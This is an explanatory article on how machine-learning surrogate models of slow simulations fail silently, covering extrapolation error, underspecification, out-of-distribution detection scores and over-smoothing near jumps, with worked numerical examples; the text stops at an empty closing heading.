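# Detecting behavioural drift and erroneous smoothness in black-box machine-learning surrogates

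## What is a surrogate model, and how can it fail silently?

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or experiment. Engineers run the slow process hundreds or thousands of times and fit a function f to the recorded inputs and outputs, so that f(x) ≈ S(x), where S is the slow process and x is a set of inputs such as the dimensions of a wing. The function f may be a polynomial surface, a spline, a Gaussian process (a statistical interpolator that also gives a variance for each prediction) or a neural network. If S is a simulation, it is called the reference simulator, and it supplies the true answer for checking the surrogate. *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (Semenova, 2025) lists uses in climate modelling, epidemiology, groundwater studies, drug development and the design of electric motors.

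The motive for building a surrogate is speed. Verrinder and Markham (2026), in *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, built one for a semiconductor laser, whose performance depends on the thickness, composition and doping of a stack of thin layers. The commercial simulator Harold needs about 20 seconds per design on a laptop. They used it to simulate 4,999 designs spread evenly across the stack's 12 free parameters, then trained a small neural network to predict six quantities, including the threshold current (at which the device starts to lase) and the internal loss of light. The network takes 0.015 milliseconds per design. With it they searched a million designs in about two minutes, which would have taken 231 days with Harold.

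"True" here means matching Harold's output. The surrogate inherits any errors in how Harold models real lasers, and Verrinder and Markham have not yet compared it with manufactured devices.

### What a held-out score covers

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the simulator's on the training examples. A large network can match those examples closely and still do badly between them, so developers keep part of the data back. Verrinder and Markham used 3,499 designs to fit the weights, 750 to decide when to stop training, and a last 750, which the network had never met, to compute the scores they published. Their main score is the coefficient of determination,

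R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the simulator's value for test design i, ŷᵢ the surrogate's value, and ȳ the mean of the simulator's values. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that returned the mean every time would score 0. The laser surrogate scored above 0.91 on all six quantities.

The held-out R² only measures accuracy on inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. If someone altered the laser network to return nonsense for every waveguide layer thicker than 500 nanometres, the upper limit in the data, its R² would not change, because no test design has a thicker layer. Two surrogates that agree inside the training distribution get the same held-out score, however much they differ outside it.

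Even inside the sampled range, the inputs that matter in use are seldom random draws. Verrinder and Markham took the 37 designs that their search picked as the best compromises between threshold current and internal loss, and ran them through Harold. The surrogate's average error in threshold current was 3.39%, against 1.92% on the held-out set, and its worst was 26.5%. They attribute the lower accuracy to the designs being near the edge of the sampled space, where there is little surrounding data. The surrogate also underestimated both quantities on average, as one would expect, because a search for the lowest predicted values favours designs whose values the surrogate puts too low.

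The way developers split the data can also make a surrogate look more accurate than it is. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, trained networks to replace one routine inside a simulation of a collapsing star. Neighbouring records in such data are nearly identical, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, so they split the data by contiguous blocks. They then ran the simulation with the network in place, a closed loop in which each output becomes part of the next input. Across fourteen networks, after controlling for network family, they found almost no rank correlation (−0.04) between held-out error and the number of steps the simulation survived.

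A global score can also understate how useful a surrogate is. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) examines a surrogate that ranks neural-network designs by their accuracy on one image dataset. Its overall rank correlation with the true accuracies stayed near 0.64 when the target changed to either of two other datasets. Its top picks stayed at about the 87th percentile throughout, which is better than a middling correlation suggests. In another study in the same paper, the global score overstated the surrogate's usefulness. Readers often have little basis for judging a published score, because the field has no standard for sampling, evaluation and reporting, as Semenova, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMRS*.

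### Drift, smoothness and silence

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training distribution. Behavioural drift is the growing difference between a surrogate's outputs and the reference simulator's as inputs move further out of distribution, where no training examples constrain the fitted function. To induce drift, Verrinder and Markham took their design with the lowest threshold current, which has an 80-nanometre waveguide, and thickened the waveguide to 1,000 nanometres. Beyond the 500-nanometre training limit, the surrogate diverged from Harold, the reference simulator. For internal loss, even the direction of the surrogate's trend was wrong as soon as the waveguide passed that limit, so an engineer relying on the curve would change the thickness the wrong way. They varied only one parameter from one starting design, and they expect the rate of divergence to depend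 on which parameter goes out of range.

Erroneous smoothness is a smooth output where the true response has a jump, a sharp front, fine detail or an extreme value. It can happen well inside the training range. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) worked with the aircraft maker Bombardier on surrogates that predict quantities such as the time an aircraft design needs to climb to cruising height. In the simulator, one design can climb fast while another with nearly the same parameters fails to take off. A surrogate fitted to minimise average error tends to draw a smooth curve between the two, so it predicts an intermediate climb time that is wrong for both.

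Bombardier's engineers had a similar problem with an earlier surrogate, a Gaussian process whose kernel builds in the assumption that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. On time-to-climb, its typical error was 17% of the output range, compared with 8% for a neural network, and 41% of its test predictions fell outside its expected margin of error, compared with 5% for the network. The optimiser that relied on it could not find a feasible design, so the engineers had to rerun the optimisation with the slow simulator. Ben Braiek and colleagues blame both the kernel's fixed assumptions and its limited capacity, so smoothing is probably only part of the cause.

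Neither "behavioural drift" nor "erroneous smoothness" is a settled technical term. Both come from *SmOOD*, where "behavioral drifts" appears in a summary of the engineers' comments. *SmOOD* uses "erroneous smoothness behavior" to mean that the network's output reacts abnormally to small changes in the input, which is nearly the opposite of the sense used above. Better search terms are "extrapolation error" and "distribution shift" for drift, and "over-smoothing" for lost jumps and fronts. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), for example, uses "extrapolation errors" and "out-of-distribution" data.

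A surrogate fails silently when it returns a wrong but ordinary-looking number with no error message. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) gives an example. Its surrogate predicts how fast an instability grows at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. For a plasma from the JET tokamak, which was not in the training data, the surrogate returned 0.11, while the physics code BOUT++ gave 1.81. A separate alarm that Vakhshouri had added did flag this case, but a user could not tell from the value 0.11 alone that it was wrong. He notes that most surrogates of this kind are used to give a single estimate, without error bars or alarms.

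Automation makes silent failures harder to notice. The Bombardier engineers told Ben Braiek and colleagues that an entire design study runs without human checks, and managers then receive one best configuration. If 3–5% of the predictions are unreliable, the study may still reach a feasible design early, and nobody may notice for quite a while that the design is poor.

### What the user can see

For detection, a black box is a surrogate that the user can query but whose weights, and often training data, are hidden. Ben Braiek and colleagues use the term differently, calling networks they trained themselves black boxes because nobody can work out their reasoning from the weights. Every detection method needs at least one of three levels of access.

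| Access | What the user has | A check it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs for any inputs the user chooses | Nudge an input and watch how far the output moves |
| Queries plus training data | Also the examples behind the surrogate | Measure how far a new input lies from those examples |
| Weights and gradients | Also the network's internals | Compute exact sensitivities, or compare internal activations with those on training data |

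Papers use different names for these access levels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) sorts detectors into black-box, white-box and open-box, where open-box detectors need training data or a change to the training procedure. *Igeood* (2022) reports results in black-box, grey-box and white-box settings. It is safer to classify a method by what it requires than by its paper's label. Some checks also need a few new runs of the reference simulator, which is a matter of budget and can be necessary at any access level.

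### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A user worried about silent failure might ask whether an input is unfamiliar, or whether the prediction for it is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats these as two related problems, but much of the later work treats them as one.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω gives the true answer. Any input outside that set is "out of model scope", whether or not it resembles the training data. The paper deals with classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. A surrogate that returns a continuous number is almost never exactly right, so its scope needs a tolerance ε chosen by the user. The scope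 is then the set of inputs for which |f(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε, where S is the system the surrogate approximates.

A model's scope does not always match the set of inputs that resemble its training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps and found that at the second step a classifier still labelled 80% of them correctly, down from 94%. A detector that rejected all of those images as unfamiliar would discard mostly correct answers. A model can also be wrong on an input that closely resembles its training data, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss that error. A surrogate that smooths over the jump in climb time fails in this way.

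A detector may also fail to measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common detectors built on a trained classifier measure whether the classifier is unsure of its label, or whether its internal features look unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence, because its training did not require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different. Guérin and colleagues object instead that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong aim. Their objection matters more to somebody about to act on a surrogate's number, for whom unfamiliarity is useful only so far as it predicts error.

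Papers do not always make clear what their reported figures measure. Ben Braiek and colleagues label an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when the surrogate's error on it exceeds the margin expected from validation data. Their OOD detection rates therefore measure how often the detector catches wrong predictions.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each query a score, with higher scores for more suspicious queries, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a surrogate answers 1,000 queries and 50 of the answers are bad. To grade the detector, someone must run the reference simulator on all 1,000 queries to find out which answers are bad. The figures below are invented for illustration.

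| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 of 950 (10%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Share of alarms that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 25 of 44 (57%) |
| Bad answers among those not flagged | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 25 of 956 (2.6%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, and so unnecessary simulator runs, but leaves more failures undetected. The harm from an undetected failure depends on how the wrong number is used. Without a detector, 5% of the answers in use would be bad.

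AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of bad answers caught against the share of good answers falsely flagged at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Straight lines through the two thresholds in the table give an AUROC of 0.87, which means the detector correctly ranks about 41,200 of the 47,500 possible pairs of one bad and one good answer. By contrast, when Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used a standard distance score to pick out pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, close to chance.

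AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, so it can mislead. If the same 50 bad answers were spread among 5,000 queries, the same detector at the lower threshold would still catch 40 of them and flag 10% of the good answers. That 10% would now be 495 false alarms, so only 7% of alarms would be right. When bad cases are this rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) favours the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of bad cases caught.

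In deployment nobody has the 50 labelled failures, so developers usually set the threshold from good cases alone. Vakhshouri did this for an alarm that uses the disagreement among five networks trained for the same task (an ensemble) as its score. He set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar plasmas, which fixes false alarms at about 1%, and then tested the alarm on plasmas with a more strongly D-shaped cross-section than any in training. The score was weak at telling new shapes from old, with an AUROC of 0.63. It was better at ranking wrong predictions above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.86, though he had not planned that analysis in advance. At the chosen threshold, the alarm fired on only 2% of the new shapes. Of those alarms, 92% flagged wrong predictions, but about 15% of all predictions for the new shapes were wrong, meaning they fell outside their error bars,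 so the alarm caught roughly one wrong prediction in eight.

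## Why do predictions go wrong on inputs unlike the training data?

Training examples constrain a surrogate's output only for inputs near those examples. Further away, the output depends on the kind of model the developer chose. Suppose the slow process is y = x², and a developer trains three surrogates on many values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user then queries each one at x = 2, where the true answer is 4, and at x = 10, where it is 100.

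| Surrogate | Behaviour beyond the data | Answer at x = 2 | Answer at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Continues in a nearly straight line | about 3 | about 19 |
| Random forest | Stays near the last training value | about 1 | about 1 |
| Gaussian process with a constant mean | Returns to that mean | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |

### How each model family extrapolates

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network adds up many units, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. The sum is made of straight segments that meet at the thresholds. Training moves the thresholds to where the data are curved, so the line stays straight past the last training point. In the example, y = x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1, where the data end, so the network continues along roughly y = 2x − 1. The error is then about x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)². It is only 0.01 at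 x = 1.1, so a user who tested the surrogate just past the edge of its data would find nothing wrong, but it reaches 1 at x = 2 and 81 at x = 10.

Any ReLU network becomes linear far enough out along any line, because it has finitely many thresholds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They proved for an idealised two-layer network (infinitely wide, trained with infinitesimally small steps) that the slope along any line out from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. When they fitted straight lines to the out-of-range predictions of ordinary trained networks, R² always exceeded 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, and they extrapolated linear functions well only if the training inputs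 covered all directions around the origin.

Networks with other activation functions (the formula each unit applies) go wrong in different ways. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and queried them out to ±6. The sigmoid network, whose units level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training output was 9. The GELU network grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit, a smoothed relative of ReLU, is flat on one side, but a fit to a symmetric curve normally uses units that face each way. At x = 200 such a network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two.

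Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their best evidence is a case where extrapolation succeeds. A ReLU network can extend y = |x| indefinitely with almost no error if its training data include the corner at zero, because the function, like the network, is made of straight pieces. Users of a surrogate don't need exact agreement, though. With a generous enough tolerance, the GELU network's predictions would have been usable some distance past the training range.

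A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree divides the input range into boxes and returns the average training output in the box that contains the query. The last box has no upper edge, so x = 2 and x = 10 fall in the same box as the training points just below 1 and get the same prediction. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that, in general, forests extrapolate to values close to those of the nearest training samples.

 

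*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) writes a random forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training outputs, Σ wᵢYᵢ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The prediction therefore cannot exceed the largest training output, so a forest trained on past corn yields, one of the paper's applications, cannot predict a record yield.

A Gaussian process starts from a mean function m(x), its estimate before it has any data, and corrects that estimate using the training outputs:

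μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (f − m).

Here k(x, X) lists how strongly the query correlates with each training input, K holds the correlations among the training inputs, and f − m is the difference between the training outputs and the mean function. Far from the data, every entry of k(x, X) falls to zero, which leaves only m(x). De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson (2020) explain in *What do you Mean?* that users normally subtract the average of the observed outputs before fitting, so the prediction returns to that average. For the function x² with inputs between 0 and 1, the average is 1/3.

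How soon the prediction returns to the mean depends on the length scale, the distance over which outputs are correlated in the process. The table uses a length scale much shorter than 1. With a longer one, the prediction would follow the curve for a while before turning back. The process can also return to a mean function that varies, as *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) illustrates. Its predictions far from the data are then as good as that function.

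None of the three answers at x = 2 looks unusual. A check that outputs stay within the range of the training outputs would pass the forest's 1 and the Gaussian process's 1/3, and would flag only the ReLU network's 3, which is closest to the truth. Large networks can also predict ordinary values. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the predictions of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant, close to the single value that would minimise the average training error. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a steadily diverging line, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion.

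### Underspecification

All three surrogates in the example could follow x² closely between 0 and 1 and earn nearly the same held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The score doesn't distinguish between these models, so incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, determine which one the developer gets.

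A simple example is an epidemic model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. Both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. In a population of a million, the model predicts a peak of about 4,300 simultaneous infections for the first pair and about 300,000 for the second.

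When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, they also obtained forecasts with peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. The same equations had generated the data, so the model's form was exactly right. The error arose entirely because different parameter values fit the early data. More early case counts would not have helped, but a separate measurement of D, how long patients stay infectious, would have.

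The same problem occurs in real data. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 1,000 predictors of eye pressure built from genetic records, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on non-British ones. Performance on British subjects was a poor guide to performance on non-British subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.135. This problem, called underspecification, also appeared in tests on deep networks for images, language and medical records, in some cases when only the random seed differed.

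Most of these models were not surrogates for simulators, but the same reasoning applies. If one input stays constant throughout the training runs, the data contain no information about its effect, and surrogates that treat it differently will get the same score. In linear tests by Xu and colleagues, fixing one input during training made errors outside the training range much larger.

### How error grew in a study of robot designs

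A tendon-driven continuum robot bends a flexible backbone by pulling on cables, which suits it to surgery and other work in confined spaces. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates to predict the shape of such a robot from its dimensions, its material stiffness and the tension in its cables. Their reference simulator solves the equations for a bending rod. They ran it on 100,000 random designs and used 80,000 for training.

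The comparison covered four neural operators, networks that return a whole curve or field instead of a single number. Two were DeepONets, which combine one network for the design with another for the position along the backbone, and two were Fourier neural operators (FNOs), which process the curve as a sum of waves. One model of each type predicted the cable positions directly. The other, the "Pose" version, predicted the backbone's position and rotation and derived the cable positions from those.

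To test extrapolation, Frieden and colleagues raised every input above the top of its training range by a random percentage. They grouped the percentages into four bins, from 0–5% up to 15–20%, and ran the reference simulator on 1,000 designs in each bin. They measured error as the size of the difference between the predicted and true positions, divided by the size of the true positions.

Accuracy improved in the 0–5% bin, reaching 97% for some models compared with a baseline of about 90%. Frieden and colleagues attributed this to stiffer backbones, which bend less and so have shapes that are easier to predict. This is plausible because a round rod's bending stiffness grows with the fourth power of its radius, so a 5% larger radius makes it about 22% stiffer.

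Further out, the errors rose. The Pose version of the DeepONet, the most accurate model inside the training range, became the least accurate outside it. The plain DeepONet's error also climbed at first but then flattened, and it ended as the most accurate of the four. Frieden and colleagues describe the other three models' error growth as exponential, though four bins are too few to distinguish an exponential from other rising curves. They suspect that the Pose models extrapolate worse because the step that turns their output into a valid rotation amplifies small errors.

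The percentage by which inputs exceeded the training range was therefore a poor measure of error in this study, at least for small deviations. An alarm that fired on every out-of-range design would have rejected some of the surrogates' best predictions. The study only tested inputs above the training range. Thinner, more flexible backbones below it would probably be harder to predict, and the same percentage deviation there could mean a much larger error.

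### How unfamiliar inputs arise in use

One common cause is a new operating regime. Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas (2026), in *How far does a random forest generalize from a 54-run LAMMPS+SPICA benchmark?*, trained a random forest to predict how long a molecular simulation takes on a computer cluster from how the user divides the job among machines, processes and threads (parallel strands of work within a process). They trained it on runs with few threads per process, then used it to pick the fastest configuration at higher thread counts. It picked correctly in the only test at two threads and in all three tests at four, but failed in all seven at eight.

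In their timings, the job ran fastest on a single machine with one, two or four threads, but with eight threads it ran fastest on eight machines, taking 4.5 seconds against 8.0 on one. The runs with fewer threads pointed towards this reversal, since going from one thread to four cut the time on eight machines from 14.2 seconds to 6.0 and raised the time on one machine from 4.4 to 5.8. But a forest cannot continue such a trend past its last training value, and this one has no way to flag queries outside its training data. The study covered only 18 configurations of one simulation on one cluster.

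A regime can also change while each input stays in its usual range, if the inputs vary together in a new way. In *Neural network representability of fully ionized plasma fluid model closures*, Maulik, Garland and colleagues (2020) study a surrogate that predicts heat flow from a temperature profile. They frame extrapolation as how well a network trained on profiles with one mean and covariance performs on profiles with a different mean and covariance.

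Users can also create unfamiliar inputs by preparing data differently from how the developer did. Frieden and colleagues divided each robot's material stiffness by a billion before training, to put it on a similar scale to the other inputs. A user who skipped that step would submit a value a billion times too large, and the surrogate would still return a shape. Vakhshouri examined input faults, among other problems, in his fusion surrogate.

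Some preparation errors make unfamiliar inputs look like training data. Developers often rescale inputs by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. If a user of the x² surrogate instead rescales a batch of values between 1 and 2 by the batch's own mean and standard deviation, x = 2 gets the same rescaled value that x = 1 had in training. The surrogate then returns about 1 instead of 4, and a detector that examines only the rescaled input cannot detect the error.

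In a closed loop, each error the surrogate makes alters its next input, so the surrogate itself produces inputs unlike the training data. This happened in Thümmler and Kuroda's simulation of a collapsing star.

A design search leads to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. As with Verrinder and Markham's lasers, a search for the lowest predicted value favours designs whose values the surrogate underestimates. Errors tend to be largest away from the training data, so the search moves in that direction.

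The same problem can affect design limits. If an engineer wants the largest x for which x² stays below 2, the correct answer is about 1.41. The ReLU surrogate from the example allows x = 1.5, where x² is 2.25, and the random forest allows any x.

A Gaussian process's mean function influences which designs a search tries. De Ath and colleagues studied searches for a minimum that check each chosen design with the slow process. If the mean is set to the lowest value found so far, the model predicts that designs far from those tested will be as good as the best known one, so the search explores them. If the mean is set to the highest value found, the search stays closer to tested designs. On ten synthetic problems, using the highest value was consistently best when a design had five or more parameters. No choice was clearly best on two real-world problems.

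Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, measured how much a surrogate's errors harm a search, using 117 benchmark problems that are standard mathematical functions rather than engineering designs. Their basic solver, which estimates a function's slope by changing each input slightly in turn, solved 67 problems to high accuracy. Replacing that slope with the slope of a neural network trained on the points visited so far reduced the count to 65. Using the same network only to propose new points, and keeping a point only if the true function had decreased enough there, raised the count to 84.

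The fall from 67 to 65 is too small to show much by itself. The gap between 65 and 84 is more informative, because both versions used the same network, training and basic solver. But checking did not guarantee a benefit, since a stronger solver solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the checked surrogate attached.

Bian and Xie also trained the network on the function's values without data on its slope, and the share of the network's proposals that passed the check fell from 70% to 15%. Values at a few points do not determine the curve between or beyond them, so this is another example of underspecification.

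## Why does a surrogate give smooth answers where the true response jumps?

Most surrogates draw a continuous curve between neighbouring training examples, which works where the true response varies gradually but fails where it jumps. A smooth wrong answer can have three causes: too few samples near the jump, training that minimises squared error, and the tendency of neural networks to learn gradual variation before rapid variation. Each needs a different remedy, but a user who sees only the output often cannot tell which is responsible.

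### Too few samples

Consider a toy curve with one input x, whose true output is

- y = x below 0.55, except in a narrow dip from 0.23 to 0.27, where y = x − 1;
- y = x + 1 from 0.55 to 1.2;
- y = x − 1 above 1.2.

A developer samples this curve at 11 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.0. The surrogate joins the sampled values with straight lines and continues the last line beyond 1.0.

| Query x | True y | Surrogate's y | Error | What happens there |
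|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | No sample fell in the dip |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.40 | The surrogate bridges the jump |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 | The line matches the truth |
| 1.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 | Outside the sampled range, but correct |
| 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.0 | The truth jumps beyond the last sample |

The dip lies entirely between the samples at x = 0.2 and x = 0.3, so the surrogate predicts y = x across it. Between x = 0.5, where y is 0.5, and x = 0.6, where y is 1.6, the surrogate rises linearly with a slope of 11. The error at x = 1.3, outside the training range, is behavioural drift. The surrogate is also outside that range at x = 1.1, but its prediction there happens to be right.

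More samples can fix the dip completely. A spacing of 0.04 or less guarantees at least one sample inside it. At the jump, more samples only make the ramp narrower. The true output is 0.55 just to the left of x = 0.55 and 1.55 just to the right. A continuous curve has almost the same value at both places, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 on at least one side, however many samples the developer adds.

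*Is there a simple model?*, a page in NIST's handbook of engineering statistics, warns that polynomial models are likely to miss a sharp falloff. If a response is smooth only in pieces, the page recommends a separate experiment for each piece. On the toy curve, fitting one line up to 0.5 and another from 0.6 would remove the ramp, but the developer would still have to find where to switch between them. The advice does not help with a dip that nobody has noticed.

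Narrow features are much easier to miss when a design has many parameters. Verrinder and Markham's laser has 12 parameters, and they simulated 4,999 designs. A feature that covered half the range of every parameter would fill 1/4,096 of the design space, so on average about one of their designs would fall inside it.

### Averaging over possible outcomes

The second cause operates even with unlimited data. It arises when the surrogate's input leaves out something that affects the result, so that the same input can go with several true outputs. Let Y be the true output, with mean μ for a given input, and let c be the surrogate's prediction. Writing c − Y as (c − μ) + (μ − Y) and squaring gives

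E[(c − Y)²] = (c − μ)² + Var(Y),

because the cross term, 2(c − μ)·E[μ − Y], is zero. The prediction has no effect on the variance, so the expected squared error is lowest when c = μ. A surrogate that training has fitted perfectly returns the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a front separates cells that contain 1 from cells that contain 0, and the first 0 is equally likely to be in cell 4, 5 or 6. The table lists each candidate prediction with its expected squared error, summed over the cells.

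| Prediction | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front at cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Front at cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Front at cell 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 |

Every real front drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, so the averaged profile never occurs. It still has a lower expected error than any real front.

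Training on absolute error gives the median outcome in each cell, which in this example is the sharp front at cell 5. But if a storm one cell wide is equally likely to be in cell 4, 5 or 6, each of those cells is empty two times out of three, so the median is 0 everywhere and the storm disappears. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that training on either kind of error can produce overly smooth weather maps.

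Averaging can also produce the same ramp as sparse sampling. Suppose an unrecorded variable makes the toy curve's jump point vary uniformly between 0.5 and 0.6. At x = 0.54, the jump has happened in 40% of cases, so the average output is 0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94, the same as the straight-line surrogate's answer. The two agree everywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. Extra samples would sharpen the straight-line surrogate's ramp but would not change the ramp caused by averaging.

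A common source of missing information is a coarse grid, which gives the surrogate one number for a whole block of fine cells, so many different fine-scale states share the same coarse numbers. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) studies partial differential equations whose large and small features affect one another, such as those for turbulent flow. He argues that in many of these problems no architecture or training procedure can fully recover what the coarse grid discards.

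Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much smoothing gives the lowest squared error. Take one pattern in the weather, such as all temperature waves of a certain length, and scale it so that its true standard deviation is 1. If the predicted pattern has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is

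σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. When the correlation is 0.5, the best-scoring forecast therefore shows the pattern at half its true strength, with an error of 0.75. A forecast at full strength has an error of 1, the same as a forecast that omits the pattern altogether.

Forecasters call this problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised both for missing the real storm and for predicting one that isn't there. The penalty is much heavier for small features. The exact formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) implies that a 50-kilometre displacement adds about 1,300 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm system as for a planet-sized wave of the same amplitude. The paper gives the ratio as 1,600, but that figure uses an approximation for small displacements, and 50 kilometres is a quarter of the thunderstorm system's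 wavelength.

Subich and colleagues tested the effect on GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts global weather. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice 3.5 days ahead was too weak and too smooth. They trained the network further with a modified loss function (the quantity that training minimises). The new loss penalises errors in a pattern's strength separately from its poor correlation with the truth, so weakening an uncertain pattern no longer reduces the loss.

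The extra training improved GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts vary realistically, from 1,250 kilometres to 160. It took about 26 days on one graphics processor. The architecture stayed the same, which suggests that the original loss caused most of the blurring. However, sharper maps can have larger squared errors. By the formula above, this happens when a pattern with a correlation of 0.5 is forecast at full strength instead of being weakened.

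### Learning slow variation first

A network can also return an overly smooth curve even when the samples are dense and each input has only one output. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, tend to fit slow variation first, which is called spectral bias. If training stops early, the fine detail remains unlearned.

Duraisamy trained a four-layer network on the sum of four sine waves of equal height, which completed 1, 3, 7 and 15 cycles across the input range, and tracked its error on each wave. The network needed 158 times as many training steps to learn the 15-cycle wave as the one-cycle wave.

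The usual explanation comes from neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks. Under this theory, after t training steps of size η, the error in a wave with k cycles is about exp(−ηλₖt) times its initial value. The rate λₖ falls roughly as 1/k² for networks with smooth activation functions, so the training time needed to learn a wave grows roughly as k², and detail ten times finer takes about a hundred times as long. For 15 cycles, the predicted factor is 225, the same order of magnitude as the 158 that Duraisamy measured.

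A jump is especially hard to learn because it contains waves of every frequency. A network that has learned only the waves up to some frequency produces a ramp instead of a jump, and the ramp narrows only as the network learns higher frequencies. Fourier neural operators, the wave-based networks that Frieden and colleagues used for robot shapes, have this limitation because their main layers discard waves above a chosen frequency.

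Duraisamy says wider networks learn all frequencies faster, but the drop in learning speed from low to high frequencies stays just as steep. Adding Fourier features, which are extra inputs that vary quickly, helps when developers know in advance which frequencies matter. In turbulence and similar problems, however, those frequencies change as the flow evolves.

Spectral bias and averaging can reinforce each other. Subich and colleagues followed a coarser version of GraphCast through training and measured its forecasts of temperature waves about 400 kilometres long. The strength of the predicted waves closely tracked their correlation with the truth. The strength fell early in training, then partly recovered as the network learned to predict the waves. Weakening a wave gives the lowest squared error both when the network cannot yet predict it and when the network lacks the information to do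 so.

The surrogate's error on its own training examples helps a developer to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | Error on the training examples | What reduces the smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Near zero | New samples around the jump |
| Averaging | Stays near the variance of the outcomes, unless the network memorises the examples | The missing inputs, a different loss, or a model that returns several possible outcomes |
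| Spectral bias | Concentrated in fine detail, and still falling | Longer training, or Fourier features |

A user who has only query access, without the training examples, cannot make this comparison.

### How a small average error hides the problem

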